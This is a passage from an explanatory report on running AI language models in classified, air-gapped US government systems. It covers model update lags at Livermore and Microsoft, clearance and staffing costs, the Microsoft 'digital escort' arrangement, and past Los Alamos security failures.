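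Los Alamos's rules for outgoing files probably protect the weights too. The government wrote such rules to protect its own secrets, but if Los Alamos's rules resemble Livermore's, they would make it very hard for an employee to smuggle out a model of several hundred gigabytes.

OpenAI and Los Alamos haven't explained what other protections the stored weights have, including whether they are encrypted, who holds the keys, and which administrators can read the files. They also haven't said what happened to the drives in the briefcases. OpenAI did promise a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and said its researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety. Cleared employees could in principle also inspect how the laboratory stores the model, but OpenAI doesn't mention this as part of their job.

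Vox's article mentions only the one delivery, so it is also unclear how often OpenAI replaces the model. If Venado was still running o3 when Keating visited, the model was nine months old. A guarded trip for every new version would be inconvenient, but a few trips a year wouldn't burden either organization much.

### Livermore's hosted models

Most of Livermore's language models are open-weight, so it doesn't have to negotiate with a supplier for them. *LLamaMe (LLM) API* (Venezuela, 2025) presented the laboratory's language model service, LLamaMe, to its users on March 13, 2025. The service became generally available in all three of the laboratory's zones in April.

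A user requests a key from an internal catalog and puts it in her program, which can then send questions to a model on Livermore's own servers. The service runs on vLLM, which Sandia's engineers also chose. It accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's commercial service, so users can connect it to existing software, including programming tools and AI agents. Simulation jobs can also call it directly.

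A companion tool, RAGged LLaMa, adds a chat window and lets users upload documents. It finds relevant passages in the documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Its developers built it from open-source software that can run offline. In March 2026, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) was still offering it only to individual projects, with limited availability.

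In October 2025, the classified zone had a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later announced an expanded list of six:

| Model | Public release | Maximum length (tokens) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 110,000 | 2 NVIDIA H100 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 128,000 | 1 NVIDIA H100 |
| e5-mistral-7b (for document search) | Around the end of 2023 | 32,768 | 1 NVIDIA H100 |
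| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 32,768 | 24 AMD MI250, apparently shared |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 128,000 | As above |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 131,072 | As above |

Livermore Computing numbers its technical bulletins but leaves most of them undated in its catalog. The bulletin that announced these models is number 598, which falls between number 594, about a user meeting on October 14, 2025, and number 603, about a meeting on March 25, 2026. Venezuela's slides for the October meeting list gpt-oss-120b as a planned addition to the classified zone, so it must have arrived after that, between about two and eight months after its release. If bulletins came out at an even pace, number 598 appeared in late December, nearly five months after the release.

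The unclassified zones got their expanded list first. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced it in bulletin 596, which would be about five weeks earlier if bulletins came out at the same even pace. The weights of gpt-oss-120b take up roughly 65 GB, which would cross Livermore's one-way link in about an hour and a half even at a tenth of a gigabit per second. Most of the delay must therefore come from other work, such as finding free processors, configuring the server, testing, and getting approval.

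Classified users sometimes get better service than open users. When Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory upgraded both zones to Llama 3.3 70B, the classified version ran on four H100 processors and the open one on two older A100s. The classified version could handle documents more than 50% longer.

The default limits would be more of a nuisance for research than for chat. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a user can make 20 requests per minute, and each key expires after 30 days. Using a model to label 100,000 simulation reports, one per request, would take three and a half days. An agent that calls the model every few seconds could use up the allowance on its own. A long job would also stop if nobody renewed the key in time.

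By December 2026, the newest models on the list were 16 months old, and Llama 3.3 was two years old. Livermore Computing had issued bulletin 610 by August, and no later title announces new classified models. The laboratory warns that its models may change at any time, so it could have added some without a bulletin. One later title announces a protected environment for coding agents, which suggests that staff have been working on tools as well as models.

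Publicly available models have improved a lot in the meantime. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on an independent index in early December, a month after its weights became public. The best models on Livermore's known list came out 15 months before that.

The air gap explains only part of this difference. None of the six models comes from a Chinese company, and the Energy Department bars DeepSeek even on isolated machines. A laboratory that avoids all Chinese models has to wait for a good non-Chinese alternative for both its open and its classified networks. Amazon released one possible alternative, Ergo, on December 1, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), though Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests.

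Hardware may be another limit. In October 2025, Livermore planned to have eight H100s for language models in the classified zone, with 640 GB of memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each would not fit, because its weights alone need about 1,000 GB. It would fit in the memory of the 24 AMD processors, but these already appear to be serving three other models. Venezuela's list of future work for the service ends with "Trying to keep up with new Large Language Models".

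### What shortens the lag

The delay shrank most at Microsoft, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. By January 2026, the company had a working service in both classified clouds, so its engineers were adding a model to a system that already handled logins, storage and billing. They also had almost two years of experience with how OpenAI's software behaves without an internet connection.

The government had also already authorized the Azure OpenAI Service as a product, and Microsoft's announcement of GPT-5.2 doesn't mention a new accreditation. Officials may still have reviewed the model, but they probably didn't have to start again. The speed therefore depends partly on what an authorization covers. A new model can follow quickly if the authorization covers a service and a process for updating it, but if it covers only one particular model, every new version has to go back to the authorizing official.

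Microsoft gives its customers most of the credit for the faster release. Douglas Phillips, the Microsoft executive who announced GPT-5.2, wrote that government users had asked for faster access and that this "influenced an accelerated release timeline". This is plausible, since a company has many services to move into a classified region and must decide which goes first, but a supplier also has a reason to flatter its customers.

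A close relationship with the developer also helps. Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI and sells its models, so it could presumably prepare for GPT-5.2 before the public release. The five weeks would then exclude that preparation, just as the 19 weeks for o3 exclude the preparations at Los Alamos.

It is hard to tell how much each of these contributed, because they all changed over the same period. Livermore provides a partial check, because it had a finished service from April 2025 and could download gpt-oss-120b on its release day without a contract. The model still took at least ten weeks to reach classified users. A small team or busy processors can evidently delay a model even when the platform is finished.

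### Why the published lags look short

The table above lists only successes, because companies choose what to announce. They have good reason to publicize a model that arrives in five weeks but little reason to publicize one that takes a year, and they have nothing to announce if a model never arrives. The typical lag for all the models that classified users would have liked is probably longer than the table's figures, and for many of those models it can't be calculated because they have no arrival date.

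Intelligence Community News' *OCI Gen AI available in Oracle’s Top Secret Classified regions* reported on Oracle's launch of a language model service for top-secret work on January 13, apparently in 2026. It mentions xAI, the developer of Grok, as a partner but doesn't give the model's version, so nobody can calculate how long the model took to reach Oracle's classified regions.

Delays become visible mainly when a company has promised a date, as OpenAI did for GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI platform for staff. On June 16, 2026, Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, reported that ChatGPT would be available there in early July. It arrived on August 31, about eight weeks late, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, describes as months of security testing. An air gap can't have caused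 the delay, because GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified work. In 2024, Chappell had avoided the risk of missing a promised date for GPT-4 by refusing to name one.

Even after a model arrives, people may not be able to use it as they would elsewhere. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official who pays for Anthropic's Claude at home said they could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil had no way to connect a program to the models, build agents or work inside an email account. The time comparison is one person's estimate, and it involves different models as well as different tools. But a classified system that lacks the same features would have the same problem, however new its model is.

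### When the customer removes a model

In 2026, the Defense Department removed an Anthropic model that was already in use on its classified systems. Anthropic had been the first AI company to deploy its models there, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified*, though this depends on what counts as deployment, since Microsoft had announced its installation of GPT-4 in May 2024. Other suppliers had also built Anthropic's models into their military products.

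Negotiations between Anthropic and the department then broke down. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on being free to use the software for all lawful purposes. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a status it usually reserves for foreign companies, and President Trump set a six-month deadline for phasing out Anthropic's products.

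On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. According to Vincent, Michael said that work on Maven, Palantir's military data system, had moved months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The designation seems to date from around the end of February, so the full move would have taken about seven months, a month longer than the deadline allowed.

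The models presumably kept working throughout, because copies on an isolated network don't depend on Anthropic's servers. The department still had to rebuild a large amount of work for non-technical reasons. Faster installation wouldn't have prevented this, but it would have made replacements available sooner.

Michael concluded that the Pentagon should not have relied on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. A single supplier might also fall behind its competitors. In May, the department had reached agreements with eight companies to put their AI products on its networks for Secret and more restricted data: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, AWS, Reflection and Oracle. Federal News Network noted that it was unclear when the models would become available.

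Some had arrived by September. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than both. In May, Federal News Network had reported that officials across the government widely considered Anthropic's tools superior and that military users were slow to give them up. Michael was defending his department's decision, so his account of users' preferences should be treated with some caution, but the models had also changed between May and September, which may explain some of the difference. He gave no versions or arrival dates, so it is unclear whether the lag is still as short as it was for GPT-5.2.

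Having several suppliers means installing, authorizing and updating several sets of models, and agreeing on terms with each company. A customer may also want a different product from the one on public sale. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, used lawsuit records to show that the military had asked for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". If a developer has to train and test a special version, classified users may get it well after the public model is released, even if installation takes only a few days.

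Anthropic and the government were still in court over the designation in September. The designation rests on two laws. A federal court in California had already ruled on one, and Michael expected the appeals court in Washington to rule on the other within a month or two. The models available to a classified customer can therefore depend on when courts rule, as well as on how long the engineering takes.

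## What cleared staff and duplicate facilities cost

A classified system needs operators, reviewers, guards and often a second set of machines. Public budgets and contracts give totals for some of these, but each covers a different mix of costs.

### The weapons laboratories' computing budget

The NNSA pays for weapons simulation at the national laboratories through its Advanced Simulation and Computing program. According to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the program received $866 million for the 2026 budget year, and the agency asked Congress for $910 million for 2027. These are the most relevant lines, in millions of dollars:

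| Budget line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Simulation and Computing, total | 850 | 866 | 910 |
| Of which: Facility Operations and User Support | 207 | 221 | 222 |
| Of which: Computational Systems and Software Environment | 264 | 259 | 264 |
| Information technology and cybersecurity, all NNSA weapons work | 598 | 688 | 935 |
| Defense Nuclear Security, all NNSA sites | 1,084 | 1,245 | 1,306 |

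Facility Operations and User Support, about a quarter of the program, comes closest to the cost of running the computing centers. It covers floor space, power, networks, system administrators, cybersecurity, a help desk, user accounts and training. Computational Systems and Software Environment pays for the machines themselves, along with system software and research on future hardware.

Neither line separates classified from unclassified computing. At Livermore, for example, the same center runs all three zones. Some of its costs exist only because of the air gap, such as paying operators to carry tapes between networks. Others, such as electricity, would be much the same at any supercomputing center.

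Some of the cost of protecting classified computers also falls outside the program. Defense Nuclear Security pays for more than 2,200 guards, who protect over 6,000 buildings and about 60,000 people. Its 2027 request comes to roughly $22,000 per person protected. This would be a bad estimate for a computing center because much of the money goes to protecting nuclear weapons and materials.

According to the Department of Energy's *LLNL FY 2027 Laboratory Tables* (2026), Livermore would receive $233 million from the computing program in 2027 and $103 million for security across the whole site. Its computing money is down from $297 million in 2025, perhaps because the largest payments for El Capitan are over.

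AI now has its own line in the computing program. A 2025 law gave it $106 million outside the regular budget. The NNSA asked for another $30 million for 2027 and plans about $80 million a year after that. The agency will spend part of the money on dedicated AI computers for its offices "at the required security classification levels", so it apparently expects to pay for separate hardware at more than one level.

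### Duplicate machines and the people who support them

It is hard to say how much of a duplicate machine's price to count as a cost of secrecy. Tuolumne is a tenth the size of El Capitan, so it added about 10% to the hardware bill if price rises in proportion to size. But scientists use Tuolumne for open research that Livermore might have paid for anyway. Unclassified projects also lost access to Venado when it moved to the classified network, a loss that doesn't appear in any budget.

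Westlund listed 13 people on a slide about Livermore's Workflow Enablement Group, which helps users with new kinds of work on the laboratory's supercomputers. Some of the 13 are collaborators from outside the group, including a contractor and someone from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The slides cover hosted language models, document search, coding assistants and a system for logging in across network boundaries.

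Thirteen is a small number of people for that list, especially since much of the work has to function in three zones. Other groups run the computers, networks and file transfers, so the thirteen aren't all the staff who support AI at Livermore. The slide also doesn't divide their time between zones, so we can't tell from it how many of them Livermore would need if it had no classified network.

Livermore gives each user $500 a year to spend on commercial frontier models, which they may use only for unclassified work. The models Livermore hosts itself are free to users. The laboratory runs those with its own processors and staff, so classified use doesn't produce a bill to compare with the commercial price.

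### What the intelligence agencies pay for cloud computing

The best-known price for a classified cloud is $600 million, the reported value of the contract AWS signed with the intelligence agencies in 2013. Rama reported in *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* that the contract covered both the first top-secret region and the later secret region.

The contract ran until 2023, so $600 million is about $60 million a year. The customer expected to pay this, but AWS may have spent more or less on the regions. AWS could recover some of its costs from later customers, and it already had the software from its commercial cloud.

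The CIA awarded a much larger successor, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), in 2020. According to Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020), AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle would compete for individual orders over 15 years. Procurement documents put the value at "tens of billions" of dollars, but the CIA never disclosed a ceiling.

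That estimate was public before the award. Levinson, in *CIA’s Next Cloud Contract May Be Worth $10B*, attributed it to a CIA presentation to industry, and Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal* cited a 2019 CIA briefing. The estimate is therefore the buyer's forecast, and actual orders could be well below it. If the total reached $20 billion, spending would average about $1.3 billion a year, over 20 times the rate under the first contract. Most of that increase would presumably pay for more computing and more kinds of service.

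Amazon has since announced a larger investment in government computing, of up to $50 billion, to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity, with construction starting in 2026. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt if Amazon spends the full amount. Comparing this figure with the price of an ordinary AI data center wouldn't show how much the security adds, because the pledge covers GovCloud, which is unclassified, as well as the secret and top-secret regions, and Amazon hasn't said how it will divide the money.

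### The cost of preparing for approval

Companies that want to sell software in a secret region have to document how it meets the government's security rules. AWS says the complexity of these rules often delays new technology by 18 to 24 months. Microsoft spent about as long preparing GPT-4 for its top-secret cloud, though probably not only on compliance.

AWS's Global Security and Compliance Acceleration program is meant to shorten compliance preparation by connecting software companies with consultants, system integrators and a supplier of pre-approved hosting. It began covering the secret and top-secret clouds with six such partners. An AWS director said the partners had cut preparation for commercial AI companies "from over a year to just a few months".

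This is a seller's claim, and AWS doesn't name the AI companies, say how many there were or explain how it measured the time. In the same announcement, AWS also promises to cut document preparation from months to weeks, so both the original and the reduced times differ from those in the first claim. Both claims concern preparation, and a government official still has to authorize the product afterward.

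The claim is still plausible. A company that has never written this kind of documentation will probably waste a lot of time on it, and a consultant who has done it before can reuse earlier work. AWS offers its own guidance for free but doesn't give its partners' prices, so it is unclear what a company pays for the months it saves.

### How long people wait for a clearance

Employees of Defense Department contractors wait an average of 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance, according to the latest figures from ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97, and the decision on its findings (adjudication) 126. An initial Secret clearance takes 197 days, including 59 for the investigation and 117 for adjudication.

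Other official figures are lower because they leave out the slowest cases or cover different people:

| Measure | People covered | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all cases, latest figures | Defense contractors | 197 days | 243 days |
| Average of the fastest 90%, first quarter of the 2026 budget year | Defense contractors | 156 days | 227 days |
| Average of the fastest 90%, same quarter | Whole government | 92 days | 205 days |

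The second row comes from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The third comes from the *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* of the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the government's personnel vetting reforms. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains that the government-wide averages include a very large number of military recruits, so they are a poor guide for contractors. None of the three rows shows the Energy Department's Q clearance separately, so waits at the weapons laboratories may differ.

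It is also hard to tell whether the process is getting faster. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that agencies had missed their time goals for nearly every phase, and that average times for initial Top Secret clearances grew between 2022 and 2025. But the Performance Accountability Council reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that investigations for high-risk jobs, including those that need Top Secret clearance, have fallen from 157 days to 60.

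The 60-day figure excludes the slowest tenth of cases, while the 97-day figure for contractors includes them. If both figures covered the same people, the slowest tenth would average about 430 days. The groups differ slightly, so this estimate is rough, but an employer who hires ten people can probably expect one of them to take far longer than the rest. Waits could grow again, because pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 by the third quarter of the budget year.

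Hiring someone who already has a clearance is much quicker. The council reports that the Defense Department takes about two days to accept a person it has already vetted. But the government now monitors cleared people continuously, and an unresolved alert can delay a move to a new contract. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors have complained that they can't find out how long these alerts will take to resolve. The backlog of alerts that needed further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter.

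### How many people an employer needs

Keeping one cleared engineer on duty at all times in an air-gapped region would take 4.2 full-time people if nobody were ever away, since a week has 168 hours and each person works 40. If each person spends five weeks a year on vacation, public holidays and sick leave, and two more in training, the remaining 45 weeks cover 1,800 of the year's 8,760 hours, so it takes about 4.9 people.

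Requiring two people to be present at all times would raise this to nearly ten. Ten separate posts with one person each, such as storage, networking and databases, would need 49 people. An operator can save a lot by letting engineers be on call from home, but an engineer who has to work inside a secure room must travel there before starting on a fault.

Clearance waits add to the number of people on the payroll. If an operator hires 50 people a year at an even pace, and each waits eight months for a Top Secret clearance, then 50 × 8/12, or about 33, are waiting at any given time. This assumes that no one arrives with a clearance, drops out or gets early access. If half the hires already had clearances, about 17 would be waiting.

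The council's data suggest that about 80% of workers undergoing vetting start work before their full investigation ends, after a preliminary decision based on partial checks. But only about half of the agencies supplied data, and the figure covers many jobs that don't involve classified information. An engineer who works only inside a top-secret region may have little to do until the final decision.

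### What clearances do to pay

The fee for the investigation is fairly small. *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*, a job board's blog post, puts the standard price of a Top Secret investigation at $5,890 in the 2026 budget year for agencies outside the Defense Department. The post says a further increase was likely in 2027, but DCSA, the Defense Department agency that carries out most investigations, keeps the 2026 rates for initial vetting in its price list.

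There seem to be no good official or academic figures for how much more cleared engineers earn. *What a Security Clearance Is Actually Worth*, a post on the same job board, notes that federal wage data don't isolate a clearance premium. It relies on ClearanceJobs' *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (2026), a voluntary survey in which cleared workers' self-reported total compensation averaged $126,125 for 2025.

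Cleared workers may earn more because they are older, more experienced or concentrated in expensive cities, so the average doesn't show the premium for a clearance. Finding that premium would require comparing cleared and uncleared people with similar jobs, skills and locations.

The survey average is still useful for rough estimates. One post filled around the clock would cost about $610,000 a year in compensation. If a new hire is paid but does no useful work during a 243-day wait, the employer loses about $84,000, or 14 times the investigation fee. For 50 hires a year, that comes to $4.2 million. Many employers will lose less because new staff can train or do unclassified work. A specialist in AI infrastructure would probably cost much more than the survey average.

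### Microsoft's "digital escorts"

When people with both a clearance and the right skills are scarce or expensive, an employer may hire for the clearance alone. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had done this for nearly ten years on cloud systems it ran for the Defense Department. Engineers in China helped maintain the systems, and US workers with clearances, called digital escorts, entered commands for them.

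These systems held Impact Level 4 and 5 data, which is sensitive but unclassified and includes material that directly supports military operations. ProPublica didn't report that Microsoft used foreign engineers in its secret or top-secret regions.

Typically, an engineer in China opened a support ticket, an escort in the United States picked it up, and the two met on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the task, such as changing a firewall or installing a fix, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the government's cloud, often with little inspection. One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these sessions each month.

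Insight Global advertised one escort job starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and technical skills were only preferred. A current escort told ProPublica that people got these jobs "because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said an escort would not know if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. Under federal guidelines for on-site maintenance, escorts should be technically qualified as well as cleared.

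Cost was a major reason for the escort arrangement. Indy Crowley, who represented Microsoft in talks with the government, said defense officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He said using them widely would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive, and called escorts "the path of least resistance".

Crowley may have been right about replacing every foreign engineer, but Microsoft could also have hired better escorts. At $18 an hour, 50 full-time escorts earn about $1.9 million a year. Fifty people at the survey's average compensation would cost $6.3 million. The extra $4.4 million is small compared with federal cloud business worth billions of dollars. The better-paid escorts might not have known Azure's internal software well enough to catch a subtle attack, but they would at least have been able to read an ordinary script.

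Microsoft replied that its staff and contractors followed government requirements. It said that global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that it checked requests for safety through an internal review process called Lockbox. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the model, said that audit logs and other controls kept the risk minimal. ProPublica found no proof that an escorted engineer had attacked the government, but said it was difficult to know whether one ever had.

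Microsoft also said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Defense Department. It found that the plan did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China, so officials who read only that plan could not have judged the risk.

Within days of the arrangement becoming public, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that engineers from any foreign country should never maintain or access the department's systems, and he began a review. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the Defense Department. It then confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in a cloud for civilian agencies, but declined to say whether it would keep using escorts. In August, Hegseth warned Microsoft and announced an audit.

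In September, the department barred cloud companies from using China-based personnel on its systems and required them to keep a record of maintenance by foreign engineers. The record-keeping requirement implies that engineers in other countries can still do some of this work, which is less strict than Hegseth's statement. Investigators can use the records after an attack, but the records don't help an escort who lacks the skill to stop one.

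The secret regions have no foreign staff, but a similar skills gap can arise there when a cleared engineer applies a fix written by a developer outside the region. The developer is at least an employee the company can screen, and the engineer can test the fix elsewhere first. Both precautions take time and money.

### Why the cost of the air gap is unknown

No public budget separates the cost of an air gap from the cost of the computing behind it. The NNSA's budget combines classified and unclassified operations, and Amazon's pledge combines air-gapped regions with GovCloud. The intelligence agencies' contracts price a cloud service as a whole.

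Some of the cost is also recorded under other headings or not at all. If a Livermore researcher loses a day waiting for a missing package, the laboratory still counts her salary for that day as research spending. A classified customer may use an old model for a year, and no one records the value of the work a better model would have done. These losses could be larger than the cost of guards and duplicate servers, but there is no public data to check this.

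Livermore is probably in the best position to produce an estimate. It runs closely related machines in three zones, with many of the same services and staff, so it could record how many staff hours the same task takes in each. AWS and Microsoft could compare the staff and servers behind a service in a secret region with those in a commercial region of the same size. None of the three has published such a comparison.

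## What past security failures on classified systems show

Official investigators have examined what went wrong when protections on classified systems failed, and sometimes what the failures cost, although the ordinary cost of an air gap is unknown. The cases most like an AI lab's problem come from Los Alamos, where the valuable items were files that scientists used every day.

### Weapon codes on an open network

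The X Division at Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons with simulation codes, programs that calculate how a weapon behaves. Like model weights, the codes were expensive to develop and easy to copy, and the staff couldn't work without them. Wen Ho Lee, a mechanical engineer, worked in the division from 1982 to 1998. The *Lowe affidavit*, a sworn statement for the FBI, reports that Lee told agents he had worked on five codes, two of them classified.

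The laboratory's computers had a closed partition for classified work and an open one for everything else. The federal indictment cites a rule against putting classified information on the division's open network, but the system largely relied on users to follow the rule. The Washington Post reported that scientists with high clearances could work with classified and unclassified data at the same time. Prosecutors said Lee used this arrangement to move 380 files to the open partition without their classified designation, then copied data onto portable tapes.

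Route Fifty's *Data from classified system fuels legal debate in Wen Ho Lee case* (2000) reported that the FBI had found evidence of at least 806 MB of transferred data and 15 tapes, and that Lee's lawyers didn't deny the transfer. That much data is less than 1% the size of a 140 GB language model, but it could hold a great deal of weapons knowledge. A speaker at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing listed source codes, the exact dimensions and materials of modern weapons, and the results of more than 1,000 nuclear tests.

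Investigators recovered six of the tapes. They found the transfers only after Los Alamos dismissed Lee in 1999, about five years after he made the tape central to his later guilty plea. Nobody proved that a foreign government received any of the files. The Congressional Research Service's *China* notes that the government never charged Lee with espionage and that some of the material was not classified when he copied it.

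Lee faced 59 criminal counts, including 39 under the Atomic Energy Act that carried a possible life sentence. In September 2000, he pleaded guilty to one count, willfully keeping a tape of national defense information, and the government dropped the other 58. He was sentenced to the 278 days he had already served and went free that day.

The judge, James Parker, apologized to Lee for "the unfair manner you were held in custody", which had included solitary confinement. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), he said the executive branch had misled him into denying bail. He apologized for the detention, not the conviction. He called the offense serious, said 278 days of confinement was not unjust, and observed that the dispute had always been about why Lee took the information, not whether he did.

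Officials disagreed about what had gone wrong with the prosecution. In its *Statement for the Record*, the Justice Department maintained that Lee's conduct was neither careless nor innocent, and blamed court rulings that made the case hard to prove without revealing nuclear secrets. The Attorney General's Review Team concluded that the FBI's investigation had gone wrong from the start. These arguments concern Lee's motives and treatment. The weakness in the computers is much less controversial, because both sides accepted that one authorized person had moved the files.

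### Two weeks without classified computing

On April 2, 1999, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson suspended all classified computing at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and he lifted the suspension two weeks later. In his *Statement by Secretary of Energy Bill Richardson* (1999), he said the laboratories had used the time to make it impossible to move data from the classified to the unclassified side within a work area. They installed hardware barriers, including tamper-proof seals over hard drives.

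Two people now had to authorize moving an unclassified file off a classified computer, much as Livermore's current rules require two reviewers. The laboratories also tightened "need to know" controls, which limit each person to the information their job requires. By the end of April, they had to have software that scanned outgoing email and unclassified files for classified content.

There seems to be no public estimate of what the halt cost. Each classified machine lost two weeks, or about 4% of its annual computing time, and the staff who depended on it had to work on other things.

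The measures that followed reached people with no connection to the problem. In June, Richardson ordered a two-day security program for everyone at the three laboratories. The American Institute of Physics' news service recounts Richardson's story of a fusion researcher who objected that he did no classified work. The laboratory's director told him he could leave and lose his job. In July, the Department of Energy (1999) announced the year's third stand-down, a suspension of normal work. This time, it planned to proceed in phases and fit the measures to each site, because it considered a single plan unwise for such different laboratories.

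### The hard drives behind the photocopier

In June 2000, managers at Los Alamos learned that two hard drives were missing from a vault in X Division. Each was about the size of a deck of cards and held sensitive nuclear information for an emergency team that disables nuclear devices. The drives turned up behind a photocopier on June 16, after being missing for at least six weeks and possibly five months.

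Richardson asked Howard Baker, a former senator, and Lee Hamilton, a former congressman, to review the incident. Baker and Hamilton (2000) reported in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* that they could not establish where the drives had been or whether anyone had copied them. They found that the written rules were generally rigorous, and perhaps too numerous, but that nobody was clearly responsible for security. Energy Department officials thought the laboratory was responsible, laboratory managers thought the department was, and a senior adviser to the University of California, which ran Los Alamos under contract, did not know that the contract assigned the responsibility to the university.

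Baker and Hamilton worried most about the effect on the staff. Rules changed often and sometimes made no sense for computing. Some employees couldn't run necessary programs that took longer than the time between bathroom breaks, presumably because a rule forbade leaving a session unattended. One employee said that the laboratory had lost half its computing-science staff in three years because of the emphasis on punishment. That figure comes from a single anonymous person, but Baker and Hamilton agreed that the laboratory was losing its ability to attract and keep good people.

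Fear of punishment also made security worse. An employee recalled that an oversight office had once encouraged people to report violations, but after reports shot up, "they started coming after us". Baker and Hamilton therefore wanted the department to drop its "zero tolerance" policy, so that people could report mistakes without undue punishment. They also recommended encrypting the drives, recording who took items from vaults, giving large collections of secrets more protection than single documents, and putting bar codes on disks, a measure that played a part in the next crisis.

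### The 2004 shutdown over disks that never existed

On July 7, 2004, Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded a student who wasn't wearing eye protection. The director suspended almost all work at the laboratory on July 16, citing a year-long pattern of safety and security problems.

The disks reported missing from Los Alamos had never existed. Mason reported in *'Missing' top-secret Los Alamos disks never existed* that an Energy Department memo concluded someone had entered bar codes for disks that the staff expected to make but never did. The employees responsible then falsified inventory records to hide the error, according to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). The laboratory had lost no information, but it couldn't know that while its records were false.

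GAO's account is the most detailed public record of how a security shutdown affects research. Los Alamos divided its work into 384 activities and rated each by risk. It rated 341 as low-risk, including administration and unclassified computing, and restarted these by mid-August. The most dangerous work and work with classified disks took much longer to restart, and the last activities fully resumed in May 2005.

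The supercomputers kept running throughout, and Livermore's staff could still use them, but Los Alamos's scientists couldn't do classified computing until mid-September. The simulation program missed three of its 13 milestones for the year and completed them in November 2004 and March 2005, partly by having people work overtime. Its managers also put longer-term research at risk to protect near-term deadlines.

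The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million, while the NNSA put the maximum at $370 million. GAO illustrates the difference with a unit whose staff cost $10,000 a day and spend 10% of their time on high-risk work. Once only that work remained suspended, the laboratory would count $1,000 a day, while the NNSA would count the full $10,000 until all work had restarted.

GAO considered neither the laboratory's estimate nor the NNSA's accurate. The laboratory had left out most of its support costs, and including them would have raised its estimate to about $155 million. The NNSA had counted people who were back at work. Nobody could calculate the real cost because Los Alamos hadn't recorded how employees spent their time. Its finance office said doing so would have required more than 4,000 new accounting codes.

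The two estimates equal about 6% and 19% of the laboratory's annual operating costs of roughly $2 billion. Part of the total is due to safety problems rather than the disks. Other Energy Department sites reported costs of $13.2 million, including $4.7 million at Livermore. Their total is a better measure of what the disk problem cost, because they stopped only their work with the most sensitive classified disks and drives while they counted them. Most finished within six weeks.

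Program managers said that almost all the delayed programs had recovered by the end of September 2005. CBS News reported that the department paid the University of California $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million management fee. In 2006, a consortium that included the university took over management of the laboratory, which, GAO notes, the university had managed alone since the 1940s.

### Workstations without removable storage

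Los Alamos had been trying to reduce its stock of portable media since an earlier loss in 2003. It had more than 80,000 disks, drives and similar items to track individually. Staff moved the data to secure networks and destroyed the originals, which cut the total to about 35,000 before the shutdown and 20,000 during it. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* reported that accountable items had fallen from 87,000 to 4,472 by January 2008. The laboratory had also closed 28 of its 142 vaults and vault-type rooms and consolidated classified material in a central one.

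A "media-less" workstation takes this idea further. The scientist has a screen, keyboard and mouse, but nowhere to plug in a disk. Fiber-optic cables connect the desk to a computer in a locked vault, and making a removable copy requires two people. The scientist can still run the same programs, but can't carry the results away or lose them.

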